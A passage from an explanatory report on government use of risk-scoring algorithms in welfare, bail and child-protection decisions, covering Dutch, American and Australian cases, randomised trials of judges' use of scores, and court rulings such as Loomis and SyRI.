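Official inquiries largely support this division. In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh. An advisory committee on benefits concluded that officials had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and exceeded them. A parliamentary inquiry found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law. The timing also supports it, since the earliest cases date from 2005, eight years before the tax authority introduced the model.

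But the model cannot be cleared entirely, because its scores also reached the teams involved in fraud investigations. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted this in its 2022 letter, after denying it four months earlier. The ministry commissioned outside research into how widely officials had shared the scores and how this had affected the people concerned.

The advisory committee recommended extending compensation from about 300 parents to others who had suffered institutional bias. In April 2022 the ministry was still considering whether to also compensate people for being selected by the model. Someone whose claim officials later approved may still have waited months for payment because the model used an unlawful input.

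The tax authority's proposed replacement was meant to fix the procedure as well as the selection of claims. In 2021 the authority tested a set of fixed signals on 500 claims for rent benefit. One signal was a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which might mean the claimant did not know what figure to enter. Staff knew why a claim had been selected and told the claimant, who could then answer the specific concern.

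### Rotterdam: 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. On average, the city investigated about the top 1,000 each year. Some had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the trained model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in another file. The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine questions about their characteristics. Its 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

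The city trained the model on past investigations labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but "fraud" also covered unintentional breaches of the rules. About half the people in the training data were labelled "fraud", compared with 21 per cent of recipients the city had selected at random. Some of the other cases came from anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the data partly reflected how the city had chosen its suspects.

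Suppose women and men break the rules equally often, but the city finds most of its female suspects through tips and most of its male suspects through neighbourhood campaigns. If 60 per cent of tips prove correct and only 20 per cent of campaign checks find anything, women will look riskier in the records. A model trained on those records would rank women as higher risk, although the only difference is in how the city selected people.

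### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out how gender affected the score, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, with all other details unchanged. The journalists scored both copies and compared how many people exceeded the cut-off for high risk. They used the same method for other attributes and for invented profiles that combined several of them.

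| Profile | Compared with | Relative chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mother with financial difficulties | Man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

The method separates the effect of one attribute from the effects of correlated attributes. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was 1.09 when the journalists changed only whether a person had a child. Other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship, account for much of the difference.

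These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher score was wrong. The city withheld the labels, so the journalists could not compare a group's scores with its recorded violations. Changing one attribute can also create unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists built a synthetic dataset as a check and got mostly similar results.

The evidence on age is more damaging. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people received higher scores, but the model was trained on very few young recipients. Its training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

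Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21 per cent of cases, the model's selections would find one in about 32 per cent. Investigating 1,000 people chosen by the model would then uncover roughly 105 more violations than random selection, but about 685 of those people would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's figure suggests the model was somewhat better than random, though the gain was small for a system that used 315 pieces of information about each person.

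The code included a test for whether groups were over-represented among high scores, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the test. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, external auditors found in 2021 that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results. Rotterdam paused the system that year. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found similar bias, that it had been unable to remove it, and that no such model could be completely free of bias.

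The city also argued that an early check can help an honest recipient. Recipients must report changes in their income and living situation, and the longer a mistake continues, the more they may have to repay. That is a good reason to contact people quickly, but a letter asking whether anything has changed would serve the same purpose without a fraud score.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

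Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the caseworkers' investigations found no wrongdoing, and they could delay applicants' payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher proportion of errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it might spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

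Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefit applications and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score. The Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide.

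The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, opposed it. Its members persuaded the designers to drop age and reduce the number of inputs, but in March 2022 they asked the city to stop the project. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

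The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results from the city and calculated how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
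| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations.

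This choice left another inequality in place, because the city could meet its criterion even if non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were flagged more often than similar Dutch applicants. In the data behind the table, about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applications needed no investigation, compared with 53 per cent of Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applications in each group, it would have flagged 35 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that needed no investigation and 26 per cent of the equivalent Dutch ones.

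### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to those from applicants with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 45 of 100 Western ones needed investigation. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.875 and each of the 45 a weight of about 1.17 makes each set count as 52.5 cases. Once the other cases are adjusted to match, nationality is no longer correlated with the need for investigation in the training data. Other inputs can still differ between the groups, so the designers had to check whether wrongful flags had also evened out between them.

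At first, in tests on older applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had widened. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared worse under the corrected one.

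The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the summer of 2023. This time, flags had consequences for applicants.

| Method | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, older applications | Neither, or almost neither | Men, about as before |
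| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The corrected model also sent more people to investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at identifying applications that warranted it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, ended the project. He later said that continuing with an algorithm that contained enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

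The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought more testing would miss the point. In his view, reweighting by nationality could leave unfairness that was hard to detect, such as towards migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also doubted that a city could legitimately use past behaviour to judge what people would do next.

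Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told journalists, whose article the Pulitzer Center republished, that this decision also had consequences for fairness. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that caseworkers discriminated and added that her group had always said so.

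### Was it the correction, the sample or the aim?

The training data explains the excess of investigations. More than half the cases in it needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data tends to give new applicants scores that are too high. Amsterdam flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising that cut-off.

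A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the new bias. Overcorrection for nationality might explain why the bias between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants reversed, but it cannot easily explain why the bias between men and women reversed too, because the designers had not reweighted the data by sex. The applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged their cases differently from the experts who examined the earlier ones. The city had admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective.

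Chance is also a plausible explanation for the gap. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants are women and the model wrongly flags 15 per cent of all applicants. A gap of 22 per cent would then mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model's true error rate were the same for both sexes, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30 per cent of applicants, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

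At the pilot's pace, De Koning's extra 12 months would have added about 6,400 applications, enough to detect a gap of this size reliably. The city could have got those figures without exposing applicants to the model's decisions, by letting caseworkers select people as usual and having experts review the model's choices separately, as it did before the pilot. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also reviewed the applications during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applicants.

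The pilot lasted only a few months and used a badly chosen cut-off, so it does not prove that predicting errors in benefit claims is impossible. But the low rate of fraud makes the task hard. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, in line with the Participation Council's figure, a model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of the other 970 would flag 97 honest people, about four for every fraudster it caught. Rotterdam's results were weak even with far more inputs, though its labels were too poor to show what a better model could do.

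The Dutch cases show that a city cannot rely on a fairness correction it has tested only on past applications. In the childcare scandal, even a correction that worked in practice would have left the demands for full repayment in place.

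## Do officials reject bad recommendations?

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers when its model failed in the pilot. Authorities that still use model scores also rely on staff, because an official can reject a bad recommendation before it harms anyone.

An official can use facts that are not in any database. For example, a benefits officer who telephones a claimant may learn that she was in hospital when the agency's letter arrived. The officer can also explain the decision under questioning, and a manager or tribunal can hold the officer responsible for it. A person can easily see some faults, such as a file with no copy of the notice. Green (2022) adds in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that public policies often have vague or conflicting aims, so someone has to decide what a policy requires in a particular case.

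Makers and users of scores both argue that officials can reject bad recommendations. Northpointe told staff who used COMPAS to override it when their professional judgement differed, and Allegheny County says its supervisors have full discretion over which reports to investigate. But this discretion is a safeguard only if officials reject the right recommendations. An official who rejected a third of all recommendations at random would look independent but protect nobody.

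### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment gives American judges a flag for violence and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A local table converts these into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the table's contents together. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore be disagreeing with local policy rather than the forecast.

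*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Wisconsin trial that also supplied the data for safe policy learning. It was the first randomised trial of the assessment in a working court. Clerks calculated the assessment for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The numbers ran in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the preliminary data cover 1,891 first arrests from its first year. The judge could impose cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

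In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the system recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
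| Signature bond when the system recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the assessment 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, probably because lenient recommendations spared some defendants bail while harsh ones led the judge to impose it on about as many others.

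To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to know how many people given bail would not have offended if released on a signature bond instead. Nobody can observe that directly, but because the assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would not offend on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group receive unnecessary bail.

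In the counts that Imai, Jiang and colleagues published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4 per cent) received a signature bond and had no new arrest or citation in the data when there was no assessment, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) when there was one. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and had a new arrest or citation fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

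In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no sign that it helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject. Even so, the judge did better than the system would have done alone, since following every recommendation would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. The judge protected some defendants from harsh recommendations, but did so at least as often when not shown the recommendations.

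### How harsh is too harsh?

Imai, Jiang and colleagues also examined whether the recommendations were too severe by estimating how bail would affect defendants. They estimated that 67 per cent would attend court without bail, 13 per cent would attend only with it, and 20 per cent would miss court even with it. They also estimated that more than 90 per cent would not commit a violent crime even without bail.

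The answer depends on how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a missed hearing or a crime. Let $c_1$ be the cost of unnecessary bail and $c_0$ the cost of the bad outcome. The researchers count a successful prevention as a gain of 1. If $e_S$ is the chance that a defendant is safe and $e_P$ the chance that bail would prevent the outcome, cash bail is the better choice when

$$(1 + c_0)\, e_P > c_1 e_S$$

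Bail makes no difference to the outcome for the remaining defendants, so they drop out of the comparison. If $c_1$ is 1 and a defendant has the average chances for court attendance, $c_0$ must be above about 4.2. In other words, a missed hearing has to be more than four times as bad as unnecessary bail before bail is worthwhile. (This simplifies the study, which distinguishes small from large bail amounts.)

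The researchers made the calculation separately for each defendant. Unless the bad outcome was treated as much worse than unnecessary bail, a signature bond was best for the vast majority, including most of those for whom the system recommended cash. They concluded that the system's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe. A county that considered a missed hearing twenty times as bad as unnecessary bail could reasonably disagree.

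The estimate also assumes that higher bail never makes someone more likely to offend, which could be wrong if raising the money leaves a defendant desperate. And it assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the judge and the defendant's later behaviour. The data left out what lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, but allowing for some missing information of this kind changed the results little.

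There was weaker evidence that the assessment affected men and women differently. The judge seemed to become more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards higher-risk men. The gap between the sexes widened, but the researchers found no clear effect on racial differences.

### Utah, where the judges were harsher

A second trial shows that an official's independence can also work against the defendant. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges were generally harsher than the same assessment. In 52.7 per cent of the cases in which judges did not see the assessment, they imposed cash bail although the system recommended release without bail. When judges saw the recommendations, the figure was 46.1 per cent. The share of all defendants released without bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent.

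The Utah judges also had less of the information that makes an official useful. They made the first decision without a hearing, from a file containing the charges, a police officer's short account of the arrest, any criminal records the judge looked up and, in half the cases, the assessment. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything at this stage, so the judge could not tell whether the defendant had a good answer to the police account. A later hearing could change the decision.

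Imai, Shin and colleagues found that whether the assessment improved decisions depended on how harmful people consider bail and crime. The more harmful they consider bail, the better the decisions made with the assessment look. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers object that a risk score does not show what an intervention would do. Two defendants can have the same score even if bail would keep one out of trouble and make the other lose his job.

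### Judges who ignored the explanation

Authorities often propose explanations to help officials spot weak recommendations. Yacoby and colleagues tested one kind with eight sitting judges from two states that use the Public Safety Assessment. Each judge worked through invented cases while thinking aloud. After making a first decision, the judge learned how small changes to the defendant's record, such as one fewer conviction, would have changed the recommendation. A recommendation that changes so easily may deserve less trust.

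None of the explanations changed a decision, even with coaching. At first the judges thought the changes described in the explanations had really happened. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they disregarded them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

Eight judges are too few to support a general rule, but their reason is respectable. They are legally required to judge the person in court rather than the sensitivity of a formula. The same explanation might be more useful to a defendant, who would know at once if the decisive conviction was someone else's.

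### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Researchers can seldom test officials with recommendations they know are wrong, because the test could harm people. The technical fault that gave some Allegheny families wrong scores created such a test by accident. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that hotline workers saw with the scores the system should have shown.

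Since August 2016, workers deciding which reports to investigate have seen a score from 1 to 20. The score is based on the risks that officials will remove a child from home and that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory. The worker can still close the report, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The fault made some database searches wrongly return zero. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but some families received the mandatory label by mistake and others should have received it but didn't. The study covers 11,802 reports, from before and after the launch, that workers could choose whether to investigate.

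The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports that carried the label on screen, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

So the workers were more likely to reject a wrong label than an average one, but they still investigated most of the families the system had flagged by mistake. At that rate, they would investigate 171 of every 300 such families. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations. The supervisor rule may also have discouraged workers from closing reports, because it added a step to closing one but not to opening an investigation.

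Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, which suggests the workers were right. When a score was too high, workers clearly corrected for it only near the top of the scale.

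The workers more reliably caught the cases that called for action than the ones that called for leaving a family alone, which helps people facing enforcement less than the reverse would. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research from Maryland in which judges discounted sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too high. Officials therefore don't always lean towards severity, and which way they lean may depend on which mistake they fear more.

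The workers' task was also easier in one respect than spotting a badly chosen target. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and a worker could notice the error by checking the family's records and finding past events that the score had missed. But if the model works as designed and gives poor families high scores because the county has more data about them, the records will appear to confirm the score.

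### Green's review of human oversight

Many government policies on algorithms provide for human oversight, and Green reviewed 41 of them. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Another 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Some refer to research on how people use algorithms, but mostly to express doubts about human oversight.

Green's first criticism is that most people cannot do what these policies expect. Research has found that people follow a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong (*automation bias*) and reject good advice after seeing the computer make a mistake (*algorithm aversion*). London police officers who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations, but frequently to detain people whom the tool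 would release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black.

Making oversight "meaningful" may not solve the problem. Under the policies that use the word, officials should be free to disagree with the tool, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree. Explanations are meant to help people understand a tool, but studies found that they can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Requiring officials to consider all the relevant information may not help either, because experiments suggest that a risk score makes people give more weight to risk than they otherwise would, without noticing.

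Green also criticises oversight policies for making bad tools easier to adopt and letting the people who chose them avoid blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective deserved some of the blame, but he had not chosen to buy the system.

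Green finds a similar evasion in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court needed to decide whether it should.

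He proposes *institutional oversight* in place of reliance on individual officials. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be used in the decision at all, and show evidence that its officials can oversee the tool and that the tool improves their decisions. It would then have to publish the justification and get approval from a democratic body before using the tool. If the tool violated basic rights or was too unreliable, having an official oversee it would not make it acceptable.

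This makes the people who choose the system responsible for it, and they can fix faults that an individual officer cannot. In the Dane County trial, for example, reviewers could have asked why the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions before the system was used and any defendant had to pay bail. But the proposal depends on who the reviewers are. A legislature that wants more detentions might approve a harsh tool, and an agency could present a favourable study of its own staff.

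Green's evidence is also limited as a guide to procedural rights, because most of it concerns how accurately people predict, and many of the experiments used members of the public rather than officials. An officer who is poor at predicting fraud may still be able to see that nobody has sent the claimant a letter. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study but contrasts it with research in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse.

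### Robodebt and MiDAS: what happened without the official

Two benefit systems went beyond decision support and largely removed the official. They are included only for comparison, to show what even imperfect staff can contribute.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office mainly held annual figures. The system spread a person's earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

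Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly declared no income in those 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her earnings came to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculated that she had failed to declare A$13,000. Before Robodebt, staff would normally have asked her employer for the missing details. Under the scheme, she had to find the payslips herself, sometimes years later. If she did not, the government treated the average as her actual income and demanded repayment.

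The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, and an average could not do that. In November 2019, the government conceded this in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. These figures count unlawful demands, so they may include people who did owe something.

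The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut to accuse people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, started running in October 2013 and could spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, including weeks when the person had no job. If the result conflicted with a claim, the system sent a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed amount. They then had to disprove the accusation, even though the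 agency had never proved it.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of cases without it, although the two sets may have differed in other ways. Staff still took part in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud. The agency repaid about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which then agreed to settle for $20 million.

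Both systems calculated the averages correctly. The harm came from using them as proof of what someone earned in a particular week, and from treating silence as an admission. An official with a payslip could have corrected the first mistake in minutes. The second was a rule about the burden of proof, and having officials apply it would have slowed the wrong debts without preventing them.

### Staff who adopted ChatGPT's answers

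Officials can make the final decision without exercising their own judgement. In May 2026, a US court ruled on humanities grants that the federal government had cancelled after staff adopted ChatGPT's classifications of the projects. The case is about funding rather than enforcement, and losing a grant is different from losing one's liberty or rent money. But it is closer to decision support than MiDAS was, because people made the cancellations. A benefits officer who adopted a chatbot's label of "suspicious" without opening the claim would give the claimant no more protection than software acting alone.

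### When oversight worked

The Allegheny workers could check the score against the call they had heard and the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and training both probably helped, and they wonder whether workers trained after the launch would do as well. An agency could preserve the skill by having new staff decide some cases before they see a score.

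Officials also differ in how well they judge when to override a recommendation. Most judges in the bail study mentioned earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but some judges do better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes how these better judges differed from the others in a sample of 62. They were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or offend. An agency that tracked the results of overrides could teach its staff which details to disregard.

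Officials also need enough time. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues link automation bias to time pressure and complicated tasks, and find less of it when people expect to answer for their decisions. An officer with 80 flagged claims to clear in a day has about six minutes for each, which is too little time to phone a claimant and check her reply.

Override rules should make harsher actions harder to take. Allegheny County required approval to leave a high-scoring family alone. A benefits agency could instead require a second signature to suspend a payment, while letting any officer ask for more documents. A second signature would not help if managers wanted suspensions. In immigration detention, for example, supervisors often overrode the score in order to detain people.

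An agency can test its own staff by withholding the recommendation in a random half of cases, as Dane County did. It should also record whether officials spotted a missing notice or an unread reply. The Wisconsin, Utah and Allegheny studies measured whether officials corrected predictions, but not whether they stopped a decision because the person had not yet had a hearing.

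## Do courts and legislation stop the breach?

When an official acts on a bad recommendation, the person affected can sometimes go to court. Judges have stopped breaches of clear legal duties. For example, *Velesaca v. Decker* concerned the duty to decide each detainee's case individually, and the Robodebt litigation concerned the duty to prove a debt before demanding payment. In those cases, people challenged what the authority had done to them. A purely advisory score is harder to challenge, because many legal protections apply to the decision, and the authority can reply that an official made it.

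Courts in Wisconsin, The Hague and Luxembourg have each addressed that reply. The Wisconsin court considered how far a judge may rely on a score, the Hague court whether a risk report affects someone before any official acts on it, and the Luxembourg court whether a score can itself be the decision.

### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge ruled out probation because of them, the seriousness of the crime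 and Loomis's record. The judge imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its formula was secret, because it described a group rather than him, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the inputs. The court responded that Loomis had the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about him, and could have corrected any mistakes. One answer listed 12 earlier arrests. He could have disputed that number, but he could not find out how much it affected his score. The court's reasoning therefore addresses errors in the data but not badly chosen weights.

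Secrecy also left the parties arguing about what the software did. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court accepted either use because considering gender made the forecasts more accurate. Loomis had not claimed a violation of his constitutional right to equal protection, and accurate statistics may not be enough to defeat such a claim. The US Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer, even though Oklahoma defended the law with figures on drinking.

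The justices agreed with much of Loomis's group argument. They accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can score high for violence without ever having been violent. They responded by restricting how judges use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It may not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

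Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings. These say that the formula is secret, the scores rely on group data, studies suggest the tool overestimates minority offenders' risk, no validation study has been done in Wisconsin, and COMPAS was designed for prison and probation staff rather than for sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court called COMPAS "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because the tool predicts reoffending while a sentence is also meant to punish and deter. The court still allowed judges to consider the score when deciding whether a defendant could be safely supervised in the community. For a defendant like Loomis, ruling out supervision means prison, so the permitted use is hard to separate from the forbidden one.

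Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that a judge may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it. Justice Abrahamson, in her own separate opinion, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe even though neither side's lawyers could explain much about how COMPAS worked.

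Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge later said it would have been the same without the score, and the justices concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. But at sentencing the judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community. A judge may be sincerely mistaken about whether a score affected a sentence, and an appeal court cannot check this from the transcript. In Dane County, researchers needed a randomised trial to measure how far an assessment changed one judge's decisions.

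### SyRI: a risk report nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Agencies could contribute up to 17 categories of personal data. One body replaced the names with codes and matched the files. Analysts at a labour inspectorate then examined the possible hits and filed *risk reports* on people they thought worth investigating. Nobody had to tell these people about the reports, which could stay on a register for two years.

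The Hague District Court (2020) learned only the outline of the scoring. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer indicators, and produced a possible hit when the total reached a cut-off. Rarity alone is a poor reason for a large weight. If one person in 1,000 rents several lock-up garages, and those people commit fraud at the same 2 per cent rate as everyone else, an indicator weighted by rarity would give them many points without helping to find fraud. The State said that the inspectorate had validated its models, but did not show the court the indicators or the evidence.

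The State also argued that SyRI only pointed out discrepancies, which officials had to examine before taking any decision with legal effects. Dutch rules prohibited agencies from basing enforcement on a risk report alone. The judges still found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, because agencies could use it for up to 20 months and the police and prosecutors could ask about it. They could therefore review the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, without deciding whether a risk report counted as an automated decision.

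Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life if the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that linking files could help combat it, but found too few safeguards to balance the intrusion. People could not defend themselves against a report whose basis they could not see. The government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and the judges could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or immigration. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because the method for the final selection was also secret. Each agency assessed only its own files, so no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data.

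The judges ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect, but they refused to order the State to disclose its models or destroy all the data. They also left a broader data-sharing provision in force and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the government did not appeal. It also reports that Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019. The city kept its own welfare-fraud model until 2021.

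The Hague District Court found that nobody outside the government could check whether SyRI had the wrong target, bad weights or too many false positives. It did not find that SyRI had any of these faults. A government could comply with such a ruling by opening a poor model to inspection, although claimants and auditors would then at least have a chance to show that it was poor.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

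The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the problem in a credit case. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to say which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

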